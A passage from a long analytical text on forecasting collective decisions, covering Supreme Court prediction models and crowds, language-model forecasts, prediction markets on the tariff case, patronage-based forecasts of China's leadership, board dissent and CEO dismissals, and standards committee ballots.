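### Two centuries of cases, and a crowd

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a model that can handle changes in the Court's membership. The model is a random forest, which averages many classification trees grown on random parts of the data. It forecast each term from 1816 to 2015 after training only on earlier terms. It uses summary measures of past agreement, such as how often each justice dissents and how far each justice's leaning differs from that of the rest of the Court.

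The model correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of votes. A baseline that predicted whichever outcome had been most common over the previous ten terms got 67.5% and 66.2% right, respectively. Katz and colleagues chose the ten-term window because it worked best in hindsight, which makes the baseline harder to beat. The model's advantage faded after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

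Stiglitz reran the model on the 2024 term. It got 75% of outcomes right, against 73% for always predicting "reverse". One of its inputs is how long the Court takes to decide, which nobody knows when the argument ends. Without inputs of that kind, its accuracy fell to 73%, no better than always predicting "reverse".

In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017), Katz, Bommarito and Blackman also analyzed more than 600,000 predictions that 7,284 people made on 425 cases in FantasySCOTUS, a free online contest. Josh Blackman launched the contest in 2009. Anyone can predict the justices' votes and revise the predictions until the day of the ruling.

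A simple majority of the crowd was right on 66.4% of case outcomes, barely above the 64.6% for always predicting "reverse". To do better, the researchers tried 277,201 rules for choosing and weighting players, each using only the players' records up to that point. The best rule was right 80.8% of the time. It ignored anyone with fewer than five past cases, took the 22 most accurate of the rest, and gave the top ones more weight.

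The researchers found the best rule on the same cases they used to score it, so the 80.8% has the same problem as a centrality measure chosen after an election. The average rule beat "reverse" by 9.5 points, and its accuracy of about 74% is a better guide to what someone choosing a rule in 2011 could have expected. That is still an improvement, and almost every rule beat the baseline.

### Language models in the 2024 and 2025 terms

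Stiglitz trained an AI language model on the briefs, lower-court rulings and argument transcripts of the 2010 to 2023 terms, then tested it on the 2024 term. It predicted 82% of 56 case outcomes and 74% of the votes correctly. FantasySCOTUS players got 76% of outcomes and 81% of votes right that term. The model's lead on outcomes was about three cases, and the players could wait until the day of the ruling to predict, while the model had only the information available by the end of oral argument.

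This was a test on past events. Meta released the underlying model, Llama 3.1, before the 2024 term began, so its training data can't have included the results. But Stiglitz used other AI models to summarize the documents, and if those were trained after the rulings, the summaries could contain information about the outcomes.

The model's probabilities are more informative than the percentages. Their Brier score on case outcomes was 0.16, where lower is better. Giving every case a 73% chance of reversal would have scored 0.20, so the model's score was about a fifth lower. Its main fault was predicting too many reversals, including in five of the six cases that the Court unanimously affirmed.

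Ideology explains only part of the model's accuracy. The model correctly predicted the votes of the two most liberal justices, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, 86% of the time, but it did worst on Samuel Alito, one of the two most conservative, at 67%. The 6–3 cases were easier to predict than the 7–2 cases, probably because many followed the usual party lines. FantasySCOTUS players also found the 7–2 cases hardest and got half of them wrong.

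Stillwell and Harrington's *Predicting the Court* (2026) tested four general-purpose language models on every case argued in the 2025 term. Much of their accuracy on individual votes came from the Court's usual ideological divisions rather than analysis of the case. The models also forecast too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. A forecaster who relied heavily on past coalitions would probably make the same mistake.

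Some forecasts from the 2025 term were public before the ruling. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* reported a forecast by SCOTUSbot, the magazine's language-model forecaster, that President Trump would lose a case on birthright citizenship 8–1. He did lose, but Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, points out that many observers expected this and that the exact coalition was harder to foresee. Feldman also notes that, after the argument in a case about police access to cellphone locations, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. The Court then ruled 6–3 that the practice counted as a search under the Constitution.

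### Betting on the tariff case

The tariff case, over whether an emergency-powers law allowed Trump to impose sweeping tariffs, was a prominent test for prediction markets. A lower court had ruled against him, so anyone relying on the Supreme Court's tendency to reverse lower courts would have expected him to win.

Traders disagreed, giving the government about a 40% chance on the morning of the oral argument, November 5, 2025, and about 25% by the end of the day. By early February, according to Adler's *One Question, Two Tariffs*, Polymarket traders put the administration's chance of losing in the mid-70s. The Superforecasters, whom the company Good Judgment selects for their forecasting record, put it at around 80% for the main group of tariffs. The Court ruled against the administration on February 20, 2026.

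Both forecasts were good, and a few points' difference on one case doesn't show which method is better. Adler, who works for Good Judgment, more usefully points out that the case covered two sets of tariffs with different legal justifications, so the Court could have upheld one and struck down the other. Good Judgment asked about each separately, while Polymarket sold a single contract on "Trump's tariffs", which would have been hard to settle after a split ruling. Anyone forecasting the decisions of a body that can amend proposals faces the same difficulty.

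### Courts outside the United States

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained a program on the text of the court's published judgments. It identified whether the court had found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights with 75% accuracy on average. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when the program learned from older cases and predicted newer ones. The court writes its judgments after hearing the cases, and may present the facts in a way that fits the ruling.

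The program was 65% accurate using only the judges' surnames. Knowing who sits on the panel therefore helps predict the decision, though the names may be partly a proxy for the country or the type of case.

This kind of work is nearly impossible at some other courts. The European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, doesn't publish dissents, so there is no record of agreement from which to build a network. Stiglitz suggests that courts could deliberately make themselves harder to predict by signing fewer opinions or revealing later which judges will hear a case. Some judges might welcome that. According to Bloomberg Government's *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns*, Sotomayor told law students that a computer system with a high success rate at predicting the Court was "a very bad thing".

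### Who had what information, and when

| Forecaster | Cases | Information available | When the forecast was fixed | Outcomes right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, block model | First 150 simple cases of each Court, 1953–2004 | Earlier votes and the other eight votes in the same case | After the ruling | – | 83% |
| Martin and colleagues, legal experts | 2002 term | Anything public | Before oral argument | 59% | 68% |
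| Martin and colleagues, model | 2002 term | Six facts per case and 628 past cases | Before oral argument | 75% | 67% |
| Katz and colleagues, random forest | 1816–2015 | Earlier terms, facts about the case and the time taken to decide it | Simulated afterwards | 70% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues, simple majority of the crowd | 2011–2016 terms | Anything public | By the day of the ruling | 66% | 66% |
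| Katz and colleagues, best of 277,201 crowd rules | 2011–2016 terms | The same, plus each player's record | Predictions by the day of the ruling, rule chosen afterwards | 81% | 77% |
| Stiglitz, language model | 2024 term | Briefs, lower-court ruling and oral argument | Simulated afterwards | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 2024 term | Anything public | By the day of the ruling | 76% | 81% |
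| Superforecasters | Tariff case | Anything public | About two weeks before the ruling | Gave the actual result about 80% | – |
| Polymarket | Tariff case | Anything public | About two weeks before the ruling | Gave the actual result about 75% | – |

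## Patronage ties and the selection of China's top leaders

Forecasters study the ties among judges or among cardinals because each member has a vote. In China, the most important ties are those to Xi Jinping, who has come to dominate the choice of new leaders since he took charge of the Communist Party in 2012.

The Chinese Communist Party holds a congress every five years to choose a Central Committee of about 200 full members. The Central Committee nominally elects the Politburo, which has about 25 members, and its Standing Committee, the country's seven top leaders. CSIS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls the real selection process opaque.

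### Turning careers into ties

A patronage tie links a senior figure to someone whose career that figure has advanced. Nobody keeps a public record of patronage, so researchers infer it from officials' published career histories. They list each job an official held, with its place and dates, and use a program to find pairs of officials who worked in the same place at the same time. *A Social Network Analysis of Xi Jinping-Era Chinese Elite* did this for 140 Central Committee members. In an example from the China-focused think tank MacroPolo (2020), Cai Qi was a deputy office director in Fujian province from 1993 to 1996, while Xi sat on the province's party leadership. This overlap counts as a tie, with Xi as the patron because he ranked higher.

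A stricter rule counts a patronage tie only if the junior official was promoted while the senior one was in charge. Looser rules that count a shared hometown or university can mislead. Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite*, found that sharing a hometown or college with a sitting Politburo member lowered a candidate's chance of joining the next Politburo by 5 to 9 percentage points.

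Shared workplaces, like large committees, also produce false ties. In *Who's Next?* (2017), Jonghyuk Lee and Victor Shih, political scientists then at the University of California San Diego, report that their data linked the official Hu Zejun to Xi because both had joined the same defense commission in 2003. They concede that China experts might not regard her as his follower.

Whom an official is tied to matters more than how many ties the official has. MacroPolo (2021) compared the networks of Xi and Li Keqiang, who both joined the Standing Committee in 2007. Before that, they had about the same number of direct connections who would later reach the Central Committee. Xi became the top leader, while Li became premier and lost his Standing Committee seat in 2022.

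### Hundreds of features and one ranking

Lee and Shih's database covers over 20,000 positions held by 4,700 officials since 1982, according to Lee's *A Data-driven Assessment of the CPC Leadership*. Lee's later models use more than 250 features for each official, including ties to top leaders, centrality scores, age, education, seniority, factional labels and the variety of jobs held.

Several algorithms, such as random forests and neural networks, each learn from past promotions which combinations of features were associated with success. A final step combines their predictions into one probability per official. *Machine-learning applications to authoritarian selections* (Lee, 2023) reports that this combined method was about 20% more accurate on past promotions than a conventional regression on features chosen from theory.

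The method doesn't show why someone ranks high, because the features overlap and interact. It also assumes that the next selection will resemble the ones it learned from, an assumption that failed in 2017.

### The 2017 Politburo

Lee and Shih trained their first model on the congresses from 1992 to 2012 and used it to rank about 170 Central Committee members who might join the Politburo. Lee published 14 names in *Xi Jinping will Break the Previous Pattern of Political Selection* in October 2017, a few days before the party announced the result.

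Three of the 14 won Politburo seats: Li Hongzhong, Chen Min'er and Chen Quanguo. Fourteen names drawn at random from the 170 would have included fewer than one winner on average, so the model did better than chance. But the three men were the party chiefs of Tianjin, Chongqing and Xinjiang, and the chiefs of these places had usually held Politburo seats. The same was true of Beijing, whose new chief, Cai Qi, also won a seat. A forecaster who picked these four men by their jobs alone would have been right every time.

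Neither Lu Hao, the model's top choice, nor Jia Ting'an, its third, was selected. The model had ranked Jia so high partly because he had been personal secretary to Jiang Zemin, the party leader until 2002. But Lee and Shih had pointed out that Xi had no reason to promote one of Jiang's most loyal followers.

Lee listed seven other front-runners whom the model discounted because they lacked the varied careers of earlier Politburo members. All seven were close to Xi, and six of them joined the Politburo. Some of the seven could not have made the model's list because the list covered only full Central Committee members. Six of the 15 newcomers were not full members, and MacroPolo found that all six had close ties to Xi.

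Lee had said that he expected the result to deviate significantly from the list. He presented the list as what past practice would have produced, so that the gap between the list and the result would measure how far Xi had departed from that practice. That is a reasonable use of a model, but it makes the list a poor test of forecasting skill, and the gap could also reflect other factors missing from the model.

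### The 2022 Standing Committee

By June 2022 Lee had moved to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, and had changed the training data. His model for RSIS was trained only on promotions under Xi, on the theory that Xi would choose as he had before. It scored the nine Politburo members who were young enough to move up to the Standing Committee under an informal rule that officials aged 68 or over retire.

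Lee tested the model by repeatedly hiding a fifth of the training data and predicting it from the rest. The AUC was about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. He also published the results of training the same method on data from the era of Jiang and his successor, Hu Jintao.

| Candidate | Known ally of Xi | Chance, Xi-era training | Chance, Jiang–Hu training | Result in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
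| Li Xi | Yes, through Shaanxi | 29% | 4% | Joined the Standing Committee |
| Li Qiang | Yes, through Zhejiang | 25% | 5% | Joined the Standing Committee |
| Chen Min'er | Yes, through Zhejiang | 12% | 3% | Stayed in the Politburo |
| Cai Qi | Yes, through Zhejiang | 11% | 4% | Joined the Standing Committee |
| Huang Kunming | Yes, through Zhejiang | 6% | 30% | Stayed in the Politburo |
| Hu Chunhua | No | 4% | 34% | Lost his Politburo seat |
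| Ding Xuexiang | Yes, through Shanghai | 3% | 7% | Joined the Standing Committee |
| Li Hongzhong | No | 1% | 28% | Stayed in the Politburo |
| Chen Quanguo | No | 0.5% | 20% | Left the Politburo |

Three of the four men who joined the Standing Committee were in Lee's top four. A random ordering would do at least that well about one time in six. The AUC on the nine candidates is 0.80, slightly better than Lee's tests had suggested. The ranking trained on the earlier era used the same features and candidates but has an AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing. The forecast therefore depended on Lee's judgment, made before any computation, that Xi's own choices were the right precedent.

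His probabilities were much worse than his ranking. They add up to about 92%, which implies less than one expected promotion, but there were four. Their average Brier score is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Part of the problem was that more seats opened than the usual retirement age implied. Two Standing Committee members had reached that age, but Xi also removed Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, who were both 67.

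### Which allies would rise

Four of the six known allies won promotion and none of the other three candidates did. Ranking the six allies above the other three, with ties within each group, would also have given an AUC of 0.80. The other features together therefore did not improve the ranking that year.

Pairing each of the four allies who won with each of the two who lost gives eight pairs, and Lee's model ranked the winner above the loser in five of them. Guessing would average four. Lee had presented the model's ability to rank Xi's followers as its main advantage over expert judgment, but the outcome gives that claim little support.

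The model underestimated Ding Xuexiang, giving him a 3% chance even though he had been Xi's aide in Shanghai, where he spent most of his career. Lee's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-off in Xi Jinping's Selection of Party Top Brass*, published in November 2022, argues that Xi preferred loyal men to able ones because able subordinates are better placed to revolt. Lee and Shih (2023), in *Machine-learning analysis of leadership formation in China*, add that even among his known allies Xi did not choose those with strong credentials. If that is right, a model that uses credentials to rank Xi's allies will often rank them wrongly.

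But this explanation came after the result, and it treats a low score from a model of past norms as a sign of weak ability, when the score may only reflect an unusual career. On a podcast from The China Project, *Postgaming the Party Congress*, the journalist Lizzi Lee suggested that Li Qiang, who had held senior posts in Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shanghai, arguably had more experience of running an economy than Li Keqiang, whom he was about to replace as premier.

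Prediction was even harder one level down, where many more allies competed for each seat. Before the 2022 congress, Lee named eight likely newcomers to the Politburo, but only one of them, Chen Jining, got in. The same chapter reports that the model was right 88% of the time when applied to past promotions to vice-minister.

Two kinds of mistake stand out in the list. One pick was for a seat that had gone to a woman at every congress since 1997, but Xi appointed no women in 2022. Another was the model's first choice, Hu Heping, who had ties to Xi through a university and two provinces. Lee noted that Xi was rumored to be disappointed in Hu and had moved him to the culture ministry in 2020, but a shared workplace stays in the data even after the patron loses interest in someone.

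### How people did

MacroPolo ran a contest to name all seven members of the 2022 Standing Committee. More than 1,000 specialists and casual observers entered, and the best entry got six right. Damien Ma, who ran MacroPolo, argues in *China's fantasy politics* (2022) that players went wrong by expecting the retirement age to hold, when closeness to Xi counted for more.

No player named all seven. That is hard to do, but the result still suggests that the players made the same mistakes. If Xi's seat was certain and each player had an even, independent chance of getting each of the other six right, one player in 64 would have named all seven, which makes about 16 winners.

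MacroPolo's own experts did no better. In *Selection 2022* they gave a 70% chance to a lineup in which Hu Chunhua, Cai Qi and Chen Min'er joined, and 30% to one in which Li Keqiang stayed. Of the three predicted newcomers, only Cai joined. Because the two chances add up to 100%, the forecast gave the actual lineup a 0% chance, so its log score is infinite. The experts thought a third lineup, dominated by Xi's allies, didn't merit serious consideration, but it had five of the seven names right, compared with four for their favorite.

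Crowds and markets made the same mistake about Hu Chunhua. In 2021 forecasters on Foretell, a site run by the Georgetown research center CSET, gave him a 61% chance of joining the committee, Chen Min'er a 78% chance of joining, and Li Keqiang a 50% chance of staying. Traders on the exchange PredictIt gave Hu a 72% chance. None of the three was on the new committee, and the Foretell crowd's average Brier score on them was 0.41. Those forecasts came more than a year before the congress, so the forecasters had less information than Lee did. The archived page for the Hu question, kept by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, shows a final crowd forecast of 2%, but the question stayed open until January 2023, more than two months after the party announced the result.

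Insiders were also wrong about the next premier in September 2022. *China poised to shake up economic leadership as reformers bow out*, in Lincoln Daily News, reported that they saw Wang Yang and Hu Chunhua as the front-runners and Li Qiang as less likely. In June, Lee's model had ranked Li Qiang second and Hu sixth.

Some forecasters looked better in hindsight. *How We Fared* (2022), by the consultancy SinoInsider, reports that one version of the firm's forecast got five of seven names right. On the podcast, Lizzi Lee joked that ranking politicians by the number of pen strokes in their surnames would also have got at least five right.

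### Leaks

A reporter with a good source was the strongest rival to any model. Days before the 2017 announcement, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, correctly named five men who would join the Standing Committee. The China Project's *Last chance to speculate on China's leadership transition* notes that the New York Times had also obtained the list.

In 2022 the podcast's host credited the Wall Street Journal with getting the lineup almost entirely right. According to Asia Business Daily's *Top Chinese Leadership Faces Major Overhaul*, the South China Morning Post expected Ding Xuexiang, Li Xi, Li Qiang and Chen Min'er to join. All of them except Chen did. Nearly four months earlier, Lee's top four had also included three correct names and Chen. The newspaper also reported in advance which four members would leave, which the model didn't attempt to predict.

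Leaks are much less reliable when they come early. CCAS's *19th Party Congress, Beidaihe* recounts that a Japanese newspaper published a shortlist in August 2017 that included Chen Min'er and Hu Chunhua. Neither was chosen. Two of the most popular rumors that year, that Li Keqiang would leave and that the anti-corruption chief Wang Qishan would stay, were also wrong. A late leak reports a decision already made, so its accuracy is little evidence that anyone could have forecast the decision months earlier.

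### When one person decides

A forecaster has to know who makes the decision before choosing which ties to measure. Measuring how central each candidate is in the whole group makes sense if the candidates need one another's support. But if one person can appoint them, as Xi or a founder who controls an AI company's board can, a single tie to that person may matter more than many ties to everyone else.

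The 2017 result gave good evidence that China's leadership had become such a body. By MacroPolo's count, about 20% of the 2012 Politburo and 60% of the 2017 Politburo had direct ties to Xi. Many forecasters in 2022 still relied on customs about age and factional balance, which last only as long as the person in charge finds them useful or can't break them. A safer forecast would have given a substantial probability to those customs being broken.

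The best training data is the decider's own past choices, but there are never many. Xi had overseen only one full reshuffle before 2022. With so little data, a forecaster can reasonably favor the allies as a group but should spread the probability widely among them, because the choice depends on one person's private opinion of each. That opinion can also change quickly. Xi purged Qin Gang, his foreign minister, a year after the congress, according to Policy Change Index's *All the Chinese President's Men*.

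## Directors' ties and decisions on corporate boards

A company's directors appoint the chief executive, approve mergers and can stop a bad plan. They vote, as judges do, but few countries publish the votes, and those that researchers can see are almost always unanimous. This makes boards the hardest bodies on which to test network methods, even though listed companies name their directors, which makes the ties between boards easy to find.

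China is the main exception. Since 2004 its regulators have required listed companies to disclose when a director votes against a proposal or abstains. Researchers count both as dissent, because a proposal needs "for" votes from a majority. *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers 878,193 proposals that the boards of 3,728 Chinese companies considered between 2004 and 2019. At least one director dissented on 2,394 of them, or 0.27%. Someone who always forecast a unanimous vote would have been right 99.7% of the time without any information about the directors.

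Dissent also rarely changes the result. Independent directors have no significant business ties to the company and are supposed to protect ordinary shareholders. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao found that 92% of the proposals these directors dissented on still passed. If that rate holds for all dissent, only about one proposal in 5,000 draws open dissent and then fails.

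Proposals are usually settled before the board meets. In a 2004 survey that Jiang and colleagues cite, company chairs put 88% of proposals on the agenda, and other insiders sponsored the rest. Directors receive the papers before the meeting, so a chair who hears that several of them object can amend the proposal or drop it. Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, suspect that the Chinese disclosure rule encourages this, because a company that must publish any dissent will work harder to settle the conflict first. The rule may therefore reduce the dissent that it allows researchers to see. Jiang and colleagues estimate that independent directors dissent at about 0.6% of Chinese board meetings, and they cite a study of Israeli boards' minutes in which directors disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% of meetings.

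### Who dissents on Chinese boards

Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024), in *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards*, tested whether a director's place in the interlock network predicts dissent. An interlock is a tie between two companies that share a director. They used lists of board members to build a network linking directors who sat on the same board. By 2013 it had 22,369 directors and 133,829 ties. They calculated each director's degree, betweenness, eigenvector centrality and closeness, converted each measure to a percentile so that years could be compared, and combined the four into one score.

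Betweenness scores mostly separate directors who sit on several boards from those who sit on one. A director with a single board has ties only to people who are tied to one another, and so is not on the shortest path between any two of them. At least half the directors in the sample had the lowest possible betweenness.

Zhang and colleagues studied 1,785 proposals at 454 companies from 2006 to 2013, each with at least one dissenting vote. About 15% of the votes were dissents. Each extra unit of centrality was associated with 11% higher odds of dissent. Differences between companies cannot explain this association because the study compared directors voting on the same proposal. The standard deviation of the centrality score is about 1.6 units, so a director one standard deviation more central than an otherwise similar colleague has about a 17% chance of dissenting instead of 15%.

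Those chances apply only to proposals that draw dissent, and outsiders don't know before the meeting which ones will. If 0.27% of proposals draw dissent and 15% of the directors dissent on those, an average director has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of dissenting on a given proposal, and the more central colleague has about a 1 in 2,100 chance. Adding centrality to a model that already included the directors' ages, professions and other traits raised its pseudo R², a measure of fit where 0 means the predictors are useless, from 0.066 to 0.068.

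Before adjustment, central directors dissented slightly less than others across the disputed proposals, with a correlation of −0.05. Zhang and colleagues explain that well-connected directors can choose seats at well-run companies, where there is less to oppose. Central directors also tend to sit on larger boards, where one dissenter is a smaller share of the votes. The positive effect appears only when the model compares colleagues on the same board, so a forecaster who ranked all directors by centrality and expected the most central to dissent most would have had the order slightly wrong.

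Centrality is linked to dissent mainly among directors who are not independent. Their predicted chance of dissent rose from 8% near the bottom of the centrality range to 20% near the top, while that of independent directors barely changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that independent directors, who are mostly former officials or academics, are less able to use what they learn on other boards and rely on powerful insiders for their next seat.

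Jiang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this. They studied only independent directors, on 859 disputed proposals from 2004 to 2012, and found that those with more board seats dissented more. When independent directors split over a proposal, about 34% of them dissented, and a one-standard-deviation increase in seats added 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points. The number of seats is a simple measure of centrality, so one would expect the two studies to agree. Their different controls and comparison groups may explain why they don't, but a forecaster can't tell from these studies how much weight to give an independent director's connections.

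Ties to the people who run or own the company look more useful. In Zhang and colleagues' model, who pays a director predicted dissent much better than centrality did. The odds of dissent were less than half as high for independent directors as for other directors on the same proposal, and less than half as high for directors on the company's payroll as for those not on it. The most likely dissenters were therefore neither independent nor employees, a group that includes people paid by a large shareholder.

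Jiang and colleagues found that independent directors also dissented less when they had a personal tie to the chair, chief executive or controlling owner. The ties they recorded were having served in the same military unit, attended the same university at about the same time, come from the same city or province, or worked for the same employer.

Many directors also got their seats through the chair. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), the journal version of Khanna and Ma's study, reports that independent directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, and in the 60 days before they or the chair left. Khanna and Ma interpret this as an exchange of favors, in which the director supports the chair in return for the appointment until the relationship ends. In Zhang and colleagues' model, directors whom a chair had appointed had 22% lower odds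 of dissent than others voting on the same proposal.

A chair's departure is public, so a forecaster could use it straight away. The 60-day result is less useful because nobody can be sure that a director is in the last 60 days until the director has left. Dissent may also cause the departure. Jiang and colleagues found that companies reappointed 45% of dissenters and 56% of directors who had not dissented. Yang finds in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that dissent over financial reporting often comes before a resignation. Some unhappy directors resign instead of dissenting, so a forecast of votes alone would miss their opposition.

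Ding and colleagues provide the best evidence that directors on different boards influence one another. They linked directors through shared boards, which produced 3.7 million pairs, and looked at what happened after regulators fined or banned one director in a pair for negligence. The other director became about twice as likely to vote against management as before, though the chance was still well under 1%, and the change lasted for years. Connected and unconnected directors had voted alike before the penalty, so similar outlooks are an unlikely explanation.

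### Friends of the chief executive

Outsiders can't see most board votes. They can see when a chief executive leaves, but often not why, since companies tend to describe dismissals as resignations or retirements. The data firm exechange scores each departure for signs that the executive was pushed out. In *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, it classifies about a third of departures from 2017 to 2025 as forced, with the share ranging from 19% in 2017 to 37% in 2018. Anyone forecasting dismissals has to decide in advance whose judgment will determine whether a departure was forced.

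Researchers have studied whether friends on the board protect a chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, found that 87% of the boards they studied were independent by the usual standard, which considers only financial and family ties, but only 62% were independent when social ties also counted. Boards that met both standards linked dismissal more closely to the company's performance and paid their chief executives less. Nguyen (2012), in *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, found that chief executives who belonged to the same social networks as some of their directors were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. The result held after accounting for the executives' ability and for the possibility that friends on the board knew more about that ability.

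*Protecting Your Friends* estimates that a school, work or social tie to the chief executive cuts a division manager's chance of an apparently forced exit by around 40%. This gives an idea of how large the effects of ties can be, although the study concerns managers whom the chief executive can remove, rather than directors.

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, studied 2,083 large US companies between 2000 and 2007. They counted a tie if a director and the chief executive had worked together elsewhere, attended the same school at the same time, or were both active in the same club or charity. About 16% of directors had such a tie in a given year, but at the bank Citi in 2001, 56% had a tie to the chief executive, Sandy Weill.

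Powerful chief executives were more likely to get new directors they already had ties to. This makes it harder to estimate how much friends on the board protect a chief executive from dismissal, because one who can fill the board with friends might be hard to dismiss even without them. The friends may be partly a sign of power, as Prevost's committee seats may have been a sign of Pope Francis's confidence.

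Fracassi and Tate dealt with this by studying directors who died or retired, because these departures break ties for reasons that usually have little to do with the company's performance. They applied the method to bids for other companies, which also need the board's approval, but not to dismissals. In an average year, 26% of the companies made at least one bid worth over $10 million. When a company's share of connected independent directors rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a bid were 1.15 times as high, which would raise the chance from 26% to about 29%. The estimate based only on deaths and retirements is much larger, at 16 percentage points, but it is imprecise and only weakly significant.

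Directors may also have reasons other than friendship to keep a poor chief executive. von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023) found that shareholders withheld more votes from outside directors at re-election after those directors had been involved in a chief executive's forced departure. A director who worries about this might hesitate to dismiss even a chief executive they have no ties to.

### Why a significant effect may forecast little

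Suppose 3% of chief executives without a friend on the board lose their jobs each year, and having one halves the chance to 1.5%. The 3% is a reasonable round number, close to what exechange's one-third figure would imply if about one chief executive in ten left each year. Halving is a somewhat larger effect than the 40% reduction for division managers.

In a sample of 2,000 companies, half of them with a friend on the board, we would expect 30 dismissals among the companies without a friend and 15 among those with one. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so a researcher would call it statistically significant and could fairly write that a friend on the board halves the risk of dismissal.

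One forecaster could ignore friendships and give every chief executive the average chance, 2.25%, while another could know exactly which chief executives have friends and how much those friends help.

| | Ignores friends | Uses friends |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each chief executive | 2.25% | 3% or 1.5% |
| Right if always forced to say yes or no | 97.75% | 97.75% |
| Average Brier score (one-sided) | 0.02199 | 0.02194 |
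| Average log score | 0.1076 | 0.1063 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Both forecasters would predict "no dismissal" for all 2,000 companies and miss all 45 dismissals. Knowing about friends improves the log score by about 1% and the Brier score by about a quarter of 1%, and it changes the forecast for any single company by three quarters of a percentage point. Of the 1,000 chief executives the second forecaster rates at higher risk, 970 would still have their jobs at the end of the year, although the AUC of 0.59 looks more impressive than the other scores.

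Chief executives are rarely dismissed in any one year, so friendships with directors change a one-year forecast only slightly. If a chief executive has a 3% chance of dismissal each year, and friends on the board would reduce it to 1.5%, the chance of dismissal within ten years is about 26% without those friends and 14% if they stay on the board throughout. The tie therefore makes a larger difference to a forecast for the next decade than to one for next year.

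A crisis has a similar effect. If a scandal or a collapse in profits raised the yearly chance of dismissal to 30% for a chief executive without friends on the board and 15% for one with them, knowing about the friends would improve the log score by 0.016, about 13 times as much as in an ordinary year. The results of Hwang and Kim and of Nguyen both concern how boards respond to poor performance, so this is also where friendships seem to matter. A forecaster should look for signs that the company is in trouble before counting the chief executive's friends.

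Odds ratios, which most of the board studies report, can make small effects look large. Jiang and colleagues give an example from Chinese listed companies, 3.0% of which have dissent each year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the money owed to a company by businesses connected to its owners multiplies the odds of dissent by 1.205 but raises the probability only from 3.0% to 3.6%.

### Practices that spread between boards

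Interlocks may be more useful for forecasting decisions that many companies make around the same time. In the 1980s, US companies adopted defenses against hostile takeovers. The best known is the poison pill, which lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if an unwelcome bidder acquires too large a stake, making the takeover much more expensive. The sociologist Gerald Davis reported in 1991 that large companies were more likely to adopt a pill if they shared directors with companies that already had one.

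In later work with Henrich Greve, Davis compared the pill with the golden parachute, a large payment promised to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover. Pills spread through shared directors, while parachutes spread mainly among companies in the same area. Companies adopted both in response to the same wave of takeovers, and the same directors sat on the boards, so a forecaster in 1984 would have had trouble predicting which practice would spread through shared directors.

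Adoption during such a wave is far more common than dismissal, so ties can improve the forecast more. Suppose that half of companies have an interlock to an adopter, and that in one year 20% of them take up the practice, compared with 10% of the other companies. Knowing about the interlocks would then improve the log score by 0.010, nearly eight times the gain in the dismissal example, although the tie changes the chance by a factor of two in both examples.

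Companies with directors in common may also share lawyers, bankers or a fear of the same bidders, and any of these, rather than the shared directors, could lead them to adopt the same defense. The pattern may not have lasted. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that directors who adopt poison pills now fare worse in the market for board seats, so a director who has seen that happen on one board might advise another against a pill.

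### No forecasts to score

None of these studies predicted a board's decision in advance, with machine learning or any other method, so there is no forecasting score to compare with those for the Supreme Court. Battiston and colleagues only simulated board votes, and the other studies estimated effects from decisions that boards had already made.

The Chinese records would allow a fairer test. A researcher could fit a model on the proposals up to 2015, forecast dissent on those from 2016 to 2019, and compare its log score with that of a forecast that gives every proposal the base rate of dissent from the earlier period. The researcher would have to fit the model to unanimous votes as well as disputed ones. Zhang and colleagues' main model compares directors only on proposals that drew dissent, so it can suggest which director will object but not whether anyone will.

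Forecasting real meetings would be even harder, because companies publish the list of proposals only when they publish the votes. Someone forecasting next month's meeting would first have to guess what the chair will put on the agenda.

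## Company ties and ballots in standards committees

Technical standards are shared rules that let different companies' products work together, such as the rules for connecting a disk drive to a computer. Forecasters have more information about the committees that set these standards than about company boards. Drafts circulate for months before a vote, and some committees record how every member voted. Members also disagree more openly than directors do, because a standard can determine whose products sell.

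### How a draft becomes a standard

The International Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) writes standards for the US computer industry. Each standard passes eight milestones, from approval of the project to publication, and the member firms vote on the important ones. Each firm has one vote, whatever its size. Members may not discuss future votes, and nobody sees the results until voting closes, so they can't copy one another's votes the way the FDA's panelists could when they voted aloud.

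A firm can vote "yes", "yes with comments", "no" or "abstain". Even after a ballot passes, the committee must address the objections that came with the "no" votes and try to turn each of those votes into a "yes", so a few "no" votes can delay a standard. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits INCITS, defines consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and requires an effort to resolve every objection.

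Other bodies use different approval rules. The group that writes the Wi-Fi standards needs at least 75% approval in a ballot of its members before a draft goes to a wider vote, according to *Wi-Fi* (2025). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet, has no formal membership. The chair of each working group decides whether a draft has "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants.

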